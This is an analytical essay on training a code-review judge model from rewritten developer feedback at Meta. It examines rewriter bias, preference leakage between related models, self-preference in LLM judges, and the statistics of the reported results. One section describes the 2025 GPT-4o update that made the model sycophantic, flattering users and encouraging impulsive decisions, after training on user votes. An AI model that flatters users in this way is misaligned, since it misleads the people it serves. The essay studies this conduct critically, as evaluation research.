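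A fairer test would score all three models against the same references, ideally both the original comments and the rewritten ones. If the CuREV model also scored higher against the original comments, rewriting would have helped it learn from the reviewers. People could also judge whether each generated comment raises the same problem as the reviewer's, whatever its wording. The refinement test avoids this flaw because all three versions had to lead to the same code.

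If a team trains a judge on rewritten critiques and tests it on critiques from the same rewriter, a higher score may only mean that the judge has learned the rewriter's style.

### Models as editors of other texts

Llama 3.1 is an old model, but newer ones also change meaning when they edit. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. They gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' edits with the students'.

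The models changed the essays more than the students did, and all in a similar direction, even when instructed to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Under the grammar instruction, Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps", which removed the student's doubt, and added that America isn't ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

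Abdulhai and colleagues measured the overall shift with embeddings, which respond to style as well as meaning, so the altered conclusions are stronger evidence than the embedding distances. An essay also gives a model more opportunity to depart from the original than a one-line remark does. The three models were small versions, and the best models of late 2026 may follow such an instruction more closely.

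Using a different rewriter may not restore the variety that CuREV lost. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models from different companies rewrote 300 personal stories. When asked simply to improve the text, all three models shifted each of the 13 measured style features in the same direction. For example, they all used fewer contractions and wrote less in the first person.

Blunt technical remarks seem hard to rewrite faithfully. *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews* (2026) describes small models trained to make toxic review comments polite. The best model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 95% for changing the tone but only 67% for preserving the content, and it often struggled when the technical context was complex. A larger model would probably do better, but the same few words in such remarks often carry both the complaint and the information.

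*Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 mostly rephrased unconstructive sentences from peer reviews of scientific papers, and some of its revisions changed the meaning. The paper recommends asking the reviewer for more constructive feedback instead, because a model can hardly add substance without reading the paper under review. Meta's rewriter has an advantage because it can at least use the diff.

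### When rewriting is worth the risk

Despite these problems, there is a good case for rewriting. If the judge's training target is "ugh, again. see 12", most of the training goes into the complaint, and only "12" refers to the code. The judge would learn to produce irritated remarks and line numbers. With only about 1,600 critiques, Meta couldn't rely on the judge learning which parts were useful. Rewriting puts every reason into the same form, so more of the training goes into how the reasons differ.

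Uniform style also does less harm to a judge than to a model that writes comments for developers. The critiques do need to convey how strongly developers objected and how sure they were, and a rewriter can preserve that if prompted to. For example, each critique could begin with one of a few fixed phrases, from "the developer rejects this issue" to "the developer doubts that this is worth fixing".

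CuREV+ gives some support to the critics' case. Ben Sghaier and colleagues introduced it because rewriting every comment had made the comments uniform and artificial, and it beat CuREV in the refinement test with fewer than half as many rewrites. Rewriting the good comments may therefore have been useless or even harmful. The experiment doesn't prove this, because CuREV+ also used a different prompt to rewrite the poor comments. Separating the two effects would require a third dataset in which only the poor comments were rewritten, using the old prompt.

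Applied to developer feedback, the same policy would keep "wrong, the null case is handled on line 12" and reword "ugh, again. see 12". This would limit the model's influence, but mainly on feedback from developers who write full sentences. If trivial issues get the shortest remarks, such as "who cares", nearly all of the judge's training text about triviality will be in the model's words.

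## How developer and model biases reach the judge

A judge is biased if its scores consistently deviate in one direction from the standard its team wants it to apply. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many issues, but biased ones accumulate. In a pipeline like Meta's, bias can come from the developers who give feedback, the filter that selects it, or the model that rewrites it.

### Where a bias starts

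Suppose a trained judge scores complaints about documentation too low. Very different faults could produce the same low scores:

| Source | Example | How a team could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives feedback, and about what | Most testers write short-lived scripts that need little documentation | Compare votes across teams and types of issue |
| Which feedback the filter keeps | Developers explain why a bad complaint is wrong, but answer a good one with a bare thumbs up | Compare the feedback before and after filtering |
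| What the rewriter adds | "maybe later" becomes "The issue is too trivial to raise." | Compare critiques with the original remarks |

Meta's beta testers all reacted to the same early collector, so the judge received no feedback on the kinds of issues that collector never raised. The voter is usually also the author of the code, who has to spend time on any fix.

Single votes would be unreliable even from a perfectly representative group of developers. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) studied real cases in which a programmer chose between two language model suggestions. Annotators reconsidered 30 of these choices for each type of task, and their majority agreed with the programmer on 83% of autocompletions, 70% of chat answers and 67% of requested edits. The disagreements probably reflect both personal taste and project knowledge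 the annotators lacked.

Mittal and colleagues also compared the programmers' choices with those of 13 judge models, including the Llama model that Meta used as its rewriter. For autocompletions, the judge models gave more weight than the programmers did to whether the code does its job, and less to whether it is explicit and clear. In chat, the models preferred longer explanations of code, while the programmers preferred shorter ones. A rewriter with such preferences may invent a functional reason for a thumbs down, such as "the check is redundant", when the developer found the suggestion hard to read. This risk is plausible, but the study didn't test rewriting.

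### Are developers wrong to dislike docstring complaints?

Meta's beta testers complained that the collector was too picky about incomplete docstrings, which are descriptions of functions inside the code. They may have been right, since a function with a clear name, such as `getUserName`, hardly needs a docstring.

They may also have disliked writing documentation. The code's author does the work, but it mostly benefits people who read the code later and can't vote on the review issue. Either motive leads to a thumbs down, which a rewriter could turn into "The missing description is too minor to mention."

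Whether developers' reluctance to write documentation counts as a bias depends on the judge's purpose. It is useful information if the judge is meant to predict which issues developers will accept. If the judge is meant to help keep the codebase easy to maintain, the reluctance is a bias, and only developers' sound objections should influence the judge.

In an example from Mittal and colleagues, a programmer preferred the edit with more code comments, while the judge models chose the one with fewer. Perhaps developers like documentation when someone else writes it. One example can't establish this, but a team could test it by having the code review model attach a finished docstring to each complaint about missing documentation. If approval rises sharply when developers can accept the docstring with one click, much of their dislike of these complaints came from having to write the documentation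 themselves. The team could also show the same complaints to people who will have to maintain the code.

Meta's hand-written rule that any existing docstring is good enough is broader than the testers' complaints. Taken literally, it allows even false docstrings, although the collector's prompt specifies that docstrings should match the code. For example, the docstring for `greet` might still say that unknown users cause an error, when the function now greets them as guests. A developer tired of complaints about incomplete docstrings might well want to know about this mistake.

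### What Meta's judge learned to reject

Training clearly made the judge stricter, though it changed few verdicts. Wong and colleagues compared the trained judge with the original Llama on 1,000 review issues. In 38 cases, one model rejected an issue that the other scored positively, and the trained judge was the one rejecting in 35 of them. If training had been equally likely to push a verdict either way, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 30 million tries.

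They inspected the 38 cases by hand and concluded that the trained judge was closer to developers' opinions. They also compared average scores for the three tags that drew the most complaints. "UseConstant" is a request to replace a literal value with a named constant, and "DedupeLogic" is a request to move repeated code into a shared function. The table gives each average with its standard deviation in brackets. The last row is a calculation explained below.

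| | Documentation | UseConstant | DedupeLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 6.28 (1.52) | 5.52 (2.54) | 6.58 (2.18) |
| Trained judge | 6.01 (1.67) | 5.05 (2.77) | 6.35 (2.40) |
| Llama's scores, each moved a tenth further from 9 | 6.01 (1.67) | 5.17 (2.79) | 6.34 (2.40) |

The average scores fell by 0.27, 0.47 and 0.23 points. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge learned what developers complain about. But the judge may have become harsher about everything, and they don't report scores for tags that drew few complaints.

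The last row shows the result of lowering each of Llama's scores by a tenth of its distance from 9, so that a 6 becomes 5.7 and a 3 becomes 2.4. The rule uses no information about the tag, the code or the developers, yet it nearly reproduces the trained judge's averages and standard deviations. The close fit doesn't prove that the judge works this way, because the rule has two adjustable numbers, the tenth and the 9. But general harshness would explain the published scores about as well as learned discernment would.

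Another test suggests that the judge became more discerning. On equal numbers of approved and rejected reviews, the trained judge matched 62% of the votes, compared with 56% for the original Llama. Rejecting more reviews at random would not have raised its accuracy, because the judge would have lost as many correct verdicts on approved reviews as it gained on rejected ones. The judge may well have become both more discerning and harsher. Meta could separate the two effects by checking, within each tag, whether scores fell further for issues that developers had voted down than for issues they had voted up.

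### Where a lower score has an effect

If the judge takes the same number of points off every documentation issue, the preference pairs don't change, because both issues in a pair have the same tag. But the deduction can still push an issue below the filter's fixed cutoff. Suppose the unpublished cutoff is 5 and the scores follow a bell curve with the averages and standard deviations above. A drop of less than half a point would then lower the share of documentation issues that pass from 80% to 73%, and the share of "UseConstant" issues from 58% to 51%. Some of the issues lost would be useful, such as a warning that a docstring contradicts the code.

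Tags can still affect the pairs, because two issues form a pair only if their scores are far enough apart, so a tag with widely spread scores produces more pairs. If the required gap is 3 points, two random "UseConstant" issues would qualify 44% of the time and two random documentation issues only 20% of the time, again assuming the scores follow bell curves. The collector would then be trained on more comparisons between good and bad suggestions about constants, even if developers cared more about documentation.

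### How many preference pairs are reversed

Take a pair with one issue that developers would accept and one that they would reject. Suppose the judge calls each issue valid or invalid, is right with probability $a$, and makes its mistakes independently. It can decide the pair only if its two verdicts differ, which happens when both are right or both are wrong. If both are wrong, the bad issue wins. Among the pairs that the judge can decide, the reversed share is

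$$\frac{(1-a)^2}{a^2 + (1-a)^2}.$$

With $a = 0.62$, this is 0.144 / (0.384 + 0.144), or about 27%. Across all of Meta's 8,400 pairs, that would be about 2,300 examples that train the collector to prefer the worse issue. The original Llama's accuracy of 56% would give 38% reversed pairs, and an accuracy of 80% would give 6%.

Some pairs have no right answer because developers would accept both issues or reject both. Under the same assumptions, the judge would still pick one issue over the other in 47% of these pairs, and its choice would be noise.

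Meta's real pairs may be better or worse than this estimate. The judge gave scores from 0 to 10, and requiring a gap between the scores should exclude many doubtful cases. The 62% comes from votes on whole reviews, not labels on single issues, and some of those votes were mistaken.

The judge's mistakes are probably not independent either, because both issues concern the same diff. A judge that is too strict on a diff may reject both issues, which produces no pair, but a judge that confuses two variables may reverse both verdicts. In the earlier invoice example, line 18 already checks `customer` but nothing checks `order`. If the judge confuses `customer` with `order`, it rejects the true warning and accepts the false one.

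DPO can tolerate some randomly reversed pairs, because the 73 correct pairs in every 100 outweigh the other 27. In Meta's tests, DPO raised the share of the collector's issues that matched human-approved ones from 11.1% to 13.5%, so the pairs evidently contained some useful information. Consistent mistakes are more harmful. If the judge always prefers a warning about a missing check, even when the check would be redundant, every such pair trains the collector to favor those warnings.

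### One model family in every role

Meta's collector, rewriter and judge all began as the same Llama model, so they may share gaps in knowledge. They may also favor text that resembles their own.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model writes training data for a student model and a related model then judges the student. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

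Their leakage score measures how much better a student does with its related judge. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under the related judge and 40% under the other, the average is 50%, and the related judge exceeds it by a fifth, or 20%. The final score averages this figure over two students. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it depended on how closely the data writer and the judge were related:

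| Relation between data writer and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Meta's pipeline has a similar structure. Llama rewrote the review comments that trained the collector, and a judge derived from Llama scores the issues the collector raises. The pipeline also used SFT, which carries a higher risk of leakage than DPO. Li and colleagues measured a leakage score of 23.6% for students trained by SFT and 5.2% for those trained by DPO. Leakage was higher for some types of question, including programming.

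The size of the effect at Meta is hard to predict. When Llama and Gemini were the judges, the scores were 16.4% and 21.9% for two student models, but with Llama and GPT-4o they were close to zero. The measure compares the judges only with each other, so a score near zero could mean that neither has a bias or that both favor the same features.

The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, so the leakage probably comes from shared writing habits. When Li and colleagues had another model remove stylistic habits from the answers, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The uniformity that Ben Sghaier and colleagues found in Llama's rewrites is one such habit. Telling the judge to avoid the bias didn't help, but correcting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

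A judge can also favor its own outputs, which researchers call self-preference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and rank all eight answers to each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked it. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The answers weren't labeled with the models that wrote them, and adding those labels reduced the gap by only 0.09 places.

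All the judges rank the same answers, so this design rules out the explanation that a model writes better ones. But it can't show whether the model or the other judges ranked an answer correctly, and the planned comparison with doctors is incomplete. A model that has learned that a treatment works will recommend it in its answer and then favor that recommendation when it judges. Llama could do the same with something false it has learned about code.

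The measured effect is smaller for Meta's own model. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models compare each other's answers to general questions. Answers from Llama 3.1 won 54.2% of the time with a Llama judge and 50.9% with judges from the other families, a difference of 3.4 points before rounding. The other families favored their own answers by 7.6 to 8.4 points. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to it. The judge gave the typical token a probability of about 50% in that text and 25% in text from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the measured bias by 61%, though this doesn't prove that predictability caused the bias.

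Much apparent self-preference is poor judgment. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) asked a judge to choose between its own faulty solution to a programming task and a correct one from another model. Llama 3.1 70B gave its own solution a 37.8% chance of being better. When they replaced that solution with a third model's faulty one, the figure fell by only 6.5 points. Across all their tests, about a tenth of the measured self-preference remained after this control. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that apparent self-preference disappears under controls, although labeling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's does change the scores the judge gives.

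Self-preference can hardly decide the winner in Meta's preference pairs, because the same collector wrote both issues, but it could raise all the scores and let more issues through the filter. A bias toward predictable text could still affect the pairs, since an unusual but correct warning might lose to a routine one. For code, however, the results of Roytburg and colleagues suggest that Llama's difficulty judging correctness is a larger problem than favoritism. Replacing the rewriter with a model from another family would reduce leakage and shared mistakes, but the new rewriter would add its own preferences.

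### How the filter shapes the next round of feedback

Wong and colleagues plan to collect developer feedback from the released system, but it will cover only the very few issues that pass the judge and the fixed filters. In Meta's tests, the finished collector reported 131 issues on about 80 diffs, and about 18 of these issues matched ones that human reviewers had approved. The published rates imply that only about 3 of the 131 passed the filters, including 2 of the 18. Future developer feedback would then cover about 2% of the issues the collector finds.

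Most of the resulting corrections come from downvotes on bad issues that the judge let through, because developers can't correct it for hiding good ones.

Suppose the collector raises 100 documentation issues, and the judge shows only 10. Developers approve 7 and reject 3, but the 90 issues they never see include 30 useful ones. The team trains a new judge on the 10 votes. It learns to hide issues like the 3 rejected ones, but also hides 2 that developers would have liked. It now shows 5 issues, and developers approve all of them. The approval rate rises from 70% to 100%, but developers see 5 useful issues instead of 7, and 32 useful issues stay hidden instead of 30.

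A team can break this loop by showing a small random sample of hidden issues. If it shows 1 in 50, each vote on these issues can count 50 times in the training data. This will annoy some developers because many of the hidden issues really are bad. Showing them only to volunteers would annoy fewer people, but volunteers may have different opinions from other developers.

### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

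On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have made GPT‑4o more sycophantic, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the votes probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

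The case shows that votes can reward something other than quality, even when millions of people use the product. It doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the votes, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published separate tests of the changes. The case also involved no written critiques or rewriter.

Written reasons might have helped if users had noticed the flattery and complained about it, but someone who enjoys an agreeable answer is unlikely to write "I liked this because it flattered me." A rewriter given only a thumbs up would probably supply a respectable reason, such as that the answer was clear and supportive, and a judge would then learn to praise sycophantic answers for their clarity. Developers reviewing code might similarly approve of a typo correction that takes a second and reject a justified request to split up a long function. A rewriter could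 turn that rejection into "The suggested change adds unnecessary complexity."

OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Such tests rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so they were poorly suited to detecting a fault that the votes had encouraged. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

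## Testing whether the judge learned from developers

A judge can predict a developer's vote correctly but get the reason wrong. Even a judge that gets both right may not improve the product if the fixed filters would have hidden the same issues without it.

A team needs separate tests of whether the judge predicts votes, whether it gives developers' reasons, and whether it improves the product. Wong and colleagues tested vote prediction on a small sample and measured the product as a whole. They report no test of the judge's reasons, although its training targets were all written critiques.

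### Twelve more correct votes

Meta's test set has 200 reviews, half with a thumbs up and half with a thumbs down. The trained judge got 124 of them right (62%), 12 more than the original Llama's 112 (56%).

If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{200} + \frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{200}} \approx 0.049.$$

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the gain is 6 points plus or minus 10. Training on developer feedback may have helped a lot or made the judge slightly worse. The interval for the judge's accuracy is 55% to 69%, so the judge almost certainly does better than guessing. The interval for Llama's accuracy is 49% to 63%, so Llama may have been guessing.

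This calculation wastes information by ignoring that both models judged the same 200 reviews. A review that both got right, or both got wrong, doesn't help show which model is better. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the reviews that exactly one model got right, and calculates how often coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven. The lead is 12 in every row below, but it is stronger evidence of a real difference when the models disagreed on fewer reviews.

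| Reviews that only one model got right | Judge right | Llama right | Gain in points, 95% interval | Chance of so uneven a split by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 6 ± 4 | 1% |
| 40 | 26 | 14 | 6 ± 6 | 8% |
| 80 | 46 | 34 | 6 ± 9 | 22% |

To run the test, a team needs the vote and both models' verdicts for each review. Meta must have had these, but Wong and colleagues published only the totals. The models may have seldom disagreed, because their verdicts conflicted on only 38 of the 1,000 issues in the comparison that showed the judge's shift towards rejection. If conflicts were as rare on whole reviews, the 6 points are probably real. But a review can contain several issues, and Wong and colleagues don't explain how the judge combines its scores into one verdict.

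A test of code review models shows how much the pairing can matter. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model finds more known defects when it criticizes and revises its own review. For one small model, revision raised the detection rate by 6.3 points on 174 code changes, according to each of three judge models. The gain was statistically significant under two judges but not the third. All three recorded a net gain of 11 code changes, so the third presumably recorded more switches both from missed to found and from found to missed.

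The 62% may also be flattering. Wong and colleagues found that accuracy was best after four passes through the training data, and if they used these 200 reviews to find that out, they partly fitted the judge to its own test. The even split between positive and negative reviews matters too. About 60% of votes on the released system are positive, so a program that approved everything would match 60% of them. A judge that was right about 55% of the approved reviews and 69% of the rejected ones would score 62% on Meta's sample but 61% on the real mix, barely better than approving everything. (As a filter it would still be more useful, because a program that approves everything filters out nothing.)

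A score of 100% isn't a realistic expectation either, since developers often disagree with each other. A second developer's votes on the same reviews would provide a human baseline for the judge's score.

### Three issues on eighty diffs

To test the product, Wong and colleagues built a list of real problems. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro review 200 diffs, and assigned each diff to at least two engineers. They kept an issue only if the engineers agreed on its tag, line number and rationale, which left about 80 diffs. An issue from Meta's system counts as a match if it has the same tag as an issue on the list and a small Llama model classifies their rationales as agreeing.

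The collector alone had a precision of 13.48% (the share of its issues that were on the list) and a recall of 9.25% (the share of the list that it found). With the judge and the fixed filters, precision rose to 78.20% and recall fell to 1.20%.

These percentages conceal very small numbers. Wong and colleagues don't give the length of the list, but they do give the number of issues that each model found, $n$, along with its precision $P$ and recall $R$. The number of matches is $nP$. It is also $R$ times the length of the list, so

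$$\text{length of the list} = \frac{nP}{R}.$$

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this is 193 × 0.3043 / 0.3058, or 192. The results for the other six models give between 190 and 195. The finished system's recall of 1.20% therefore means about 2.3 matches, and its precision of 78.20% means that it showed about 2.9 issues, or one for every 27 diffs. The counts aren't whole numbers because the published figures are averages.

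There were so few issues that one more false issue passing the filters in each run would have greatly changed the result, lowering precision to about 58%. Averaging over many runs reduces the effect of randomness in the models' output, but every run uses the same 80 diffs, and a different 80 could easily have given a different result.

### Why the comparison with Claude doesn't rank the judges

Wong and colleagues also built a version that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extra training, as both collector and judge, followed by rule-based filters. This version had a precision of 51.63% and a recall of 11.45%. They conclude that precision was lower because Claude, as the judge, was worse at telling valid issues from invalid ones. The counts below are calculated from their percentages and a list of 192 issues.

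| | Meta's models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Issues from the collector | 131 | 193 |
| Of these, on the list | 18 | 59 |
| Issues shown after filtering | 3 | 43 |
| Of these, on the list | 2 | 22 |

A filter with a cutoff can usually gain precision by giving up recall. If Meta had raised the cutoff for Claude's scores until only 3 issues passed, all 3 might have been on the list. If it had lowered its own judge's cutoff until 43 issues passed, at least 25 of them would have been off the list, because the collector had found only 18 that were on it. The two systems were compared at different points on their precision-recall curves, and one point from each can't show which curve is higher.

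In the table, Meta's filters passed 13% of the issues on the list and less than 1% of the others, while Claude's passed 37% and 15%. Meta's filters could well be better at telling listed issues from unlisted ones. But this evidence rests on an average of less than one unlisted issue per run, and the fixed filters may account for some of the difference.

For a fair comparison, both judges should score the same issues and show the same number of them. A team could take the 131 issues from Meta's collector, have each judge rank them, and count the matches among the top 20.

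### How much of the improvement came from developer feedback

The rise from 13% to 78% combines the effects of the trained judge, the hand-written advice in its prompt, and the fixed filters. Wong and colleagues publish results with none of these and with all of them. They could measure what the judge adds by running the fixed filters alone. They could measure what developer feedback adds by replacing the trained judge with the original Llama, keeping the prompt and the number of issues shown the same.

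The collector's DPO training is a slightly cleaner test because it doesn't use the fixed filters. DPO on pairs scored by the judge raised the number of the collector's issues that were on the list from 14 or 15 to about 18, while the total number it reported hardly changed. DPO without the earlier SFT gave a higher precision, 14.56%, but only because the collector reported fewer issues, 103 compared with 138 for the original Llama. The number on the list stayed at about 15.

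Three more matches on 80 diffs is a modest gain. It also can't be attributed to developer feedback, because Wong and colleagues don't report a collector trained on pairs scored by the original Llama. Such pairs might have helped just as much.

The list has biases, most of which Wong and colleagues acknowledge. Every issue on it came from GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, which favors those three models. The engineers did not look for problems that all three had missed, so a valid issue that only Meta's collector found would count as false. The engineers could see which model had raised each issue, which may have helped Claude. The matching rule can also reject correct warnings, because the collector can make up tags. A warning tagged "NullCheck" fails if the same problem is listed as "NullSafety".

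Such lists are hard to complete even with more effort. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) examined a list of 136 expert-labeled issues in 50 code changes. Although others had already revised the list, they found 41 more concerns that at least three independent review tools had raised. Many of those they checked were real bugs.

Developers' reactions to the released system don't depend on the list. Each week, 60% of votes are thumbs up, with a confidence interval of plus or minus 10%. If this is a 95% interval, it implies only about 90 votes a week, though more than 5,000 engineers can use the system. Wong and colleagues report that helpfulness tends to rise with precision, but not in proportion, and suspect that their benchmark is too small to predict helpfulness well. Developers can also find an issue unhelpful even when it is correct.

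The 60% figure has no comparison group. Meta could test whether the trained judge raises it by randomly assigning diffs to that judge or to the original Llama, then comparing the votes. Developers would see only a few issues with either judge, so the experiment would take months at the current rate of voting.

### Code review in late 2026

These results date from mid-2025, and the Llama model behind them was already a year old. Code review models have improved a lot since. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested review models on 1,000 open-source code changes, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had caught 47.7%. The five-comment limit also avoids the problem with Meta's comparison, because no model can raise its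 score by commenting more.

Meta's 9.25% is not directly comparable because its list included style and documentation issues. But as collectors improve, a strict filter discards more valid issues. Meta's filters removed about 15 of the 18 valid issues that a weak collector had found. If equally strict filters were applied to a collector that finds 72% of the bugs, about 9% would reach the developer.

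Private code is still harder, and performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from one large company's own repositories, partly because more of the bugs depended on knowledge from outside the diff. A judge trained on a company's own feedback might still help here.

Deployed tools also still trade off precision against recall. Zhang and colleagues measured 15 of them on public GitHub projects by checking whether developers later fixed what the tools pointed out. For the median tool, developers acted on 63.4% of the suggestions, which covered 35.5% of the problems developers fixed. CodeRabbit had the highest recall and the second-lowest precision. Pereira and colleagues found a more extreme case in Gemini Code Assist. Its comments were useful 78.0% of the time, which alone would suggest an excellent reviewer, but they identified only 8.1% of the known defects.

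### An experiment that would settle it

To find out what a judge learns from developers, a team could train four copies of the same model as judges, changing only the training targets. Each judge would train for the same number of steps on the same set of about 1,600 review issues that have both a vote and a usable written remark.

| Condition | Target for the greeting example |
|---|---|
| Votes only | "Invalid." |
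| Raw remarks | "ugh, again. see 12. Invalid." |
| Rewritten remarks | "Line 12 already returns when user is null. Invalid." |
| Invented critiques | "The question is too vague to act on. Invalid." |

For the invented critiques, the team gives the rewriter the vote, the diff and the issue, but hides the developer's remark. The team can then use the same issues in every condition and, before any training, check each invented reason against the one the developer gave.

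The votes-only judge is necessary because votes are much easier to collect than remarks. If it predicts votes as well as the judges trained on remarks, the written feedback doesn't improve vote prediction, though it may still teach a judge to explain its verdicts. Comparing the judge trained on raw remarks with the one trained on rewritten remarks shows whether the rewriter helps or harms.

The comparison between rewritten and invented critiques matters most for Meta's approach. The same rewriter produces both kinds, in the same style and with the same verdicts, and both let the judge write a reason before its verdict. They differ in whether the rewriter knew the developer's reason. If judges trained on the two kinds perform equally well, the developers contributed only their votes, and everything else the judge learned from the critiques came from the rewriter.

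The tests should also be run on the untrained model and on a judge trained on critiques that the rewriter wrote to fit randomly shuffled votes. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why. They trained a small model to write review comments, using DPO on pairs of suggestions that developers had accepted and ignored, and trained another copy with the labels swapped. On whole code changes, the model with the real labels scored 56.3% on a combined measure of precision and recall, and the one with swapped labels scored 50.2%, so the labels evidently carry information. But the model scored 56.2% after SFT alone, before any DPO, so most of the gap came from the wrong labels making the model worse, and DPO on the right ones added almost nothing. The test set had only 60 changes, so all of these scores are uncertain by about 10 points either way.

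No model should edit the test data. If the rewriter wrote the references, a judge trained on its style would have an advantage, as with the rewritten review comments. Some of the votes should be ones without remarks, because developers who leave none may have different objections. The test should also use different diffs from the training, and preferably different developers.

To test whether the judge learned developers' reasons, people would decide whether its critique and the developer's remark give the same reason, without knowing which judge wrote the critique. If the developer wrote "See 12", the critique "line 12 already returns" would match, but "too vague" would not. Each pair needs more than one reader because experts can disagree. When three experts labeled 60 review comments for Pereira and colleagues, agreement between two experts ranged from 48% to 75%.

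Public tools may soon provide more of this material. Since August 2026, developers have been able to give a reason when they resolve a comment from GitHub's review tool (GitHub, *Copilot code review*, 2026). These reasons would suit the test if GitHub keeps them in the developers' own words.

A test of the product would run each judge in the same pipeline, with cutoffs set to let the same number of issues through. It could measure votes on those issues or the quality of the final code. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) ran hidden tests on code changes before and after models had reviewed and revised them. In 40 completed runs on 12 programming problems, no result changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Fixing the kind of code quality issues Meta looks for would be even less likely to change such results, so votes are probably the more sensitive measure.

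### How many votes the experiment needs

Suppose two judges differ by 6 points in how often they match votes, as Meta's did. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a paired test needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, d}{0.06^2}$$

votes, where $d$ is the share of items that exactly one of the two judges gets right.

| Design | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Paired, $d$ = 10% | 220 |
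| Paired, $d$ = 20% | 440 |
| Paired, $d$ = 30% | 650 |
| Different items for each judge | 1,050 per judge |

Meta's 200 reviews would have been nearly enough if the judges had rarely disagreed. But if $d$ had been 30%, a test of that size could have reliably detected only differences of about 11 points or more.

The team can compare the four judges in several ways, but each added comparison raises the risk of a false alarm. If the team plans three comparisons and tightens the significance level to match, it needs about 870 votes at a $d$ of 30%. Issues from the same diff tend to succeed or fail together, so 1,000 votes is a safer target. The team should also train each judge several times, because two runs on identical data can differ by a point or two by chance.

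Reading reasons takes longer than counting votes, and testing four judges on 1,000 items would mean reading 4,000 critiques. With 300 items, the team could detect a difference of about 10 points. That may be enough, since invented critiques should match the developer's reason much less often than faithful rewrites do, and a judge that learned from this difference should show it in its own critiques.

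Meta could collect 1,000 test votes from a beta test smaller than its first, which covered 1,500 diffs. With an average of 1.6 issues per diff and testers reacting to two thirds of them, about 940 diffs would be enough. A company that relies on ordinary users, 5% of whom might respond, would have to show them 20,000 issues to get as many votes.

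## Other ways to learn from human critiques

Meta used supervised fine-tuning to train its judge to imitate developers' remarks after a model had rewritten them as critiques. One alternative is to have the judge write its own critiques and check them against the human one. Another is to train the judge on critiques written by models and collect only votes or preferences from people.

The options differ in what happens when a model misunderstands a remark such as "ugh, again. see 12":

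| Use of the remark | What the judge trains on | Result of a misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Text to imitate | The rewritten remark | The judge learns to write the mistake |
| Reference | Its own critiques, with extra reward for those that agree with the remark | Some good critiques lose the extra reward, and some bad ones may get it |
| None | Critiques that a model wrote | None, but the judge never learns the developer's reason either |

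### Rewarding agreement with a human critique

Wang and colleagues, who found that correct verdicts often come with flawed critiques, developed a method to reduce the problem called reward modeling from natural language human feedback (RM-NLHF). It trains the judge with reinforcement learning. The judge writes several evaluations of the same item, each one gets a reward, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable.

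For each item, the judge reads a question and two answers and writes eight evaluations, each with a critique and a verdict. GPT-5 mini then lists the core points of the judge's critique and of the human one. A point is core if it could justify the choice of winner by itself, and two points match only if they make the same claim about the same answer. Precision $P$ is the share of the judge's core points that match a human one, recall $R$ is the share of the human's core points that the judge found, and $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$ combines them. The reward is

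$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 \le 0.5 \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, a number from 0 to 1, sets the size of the bonus.

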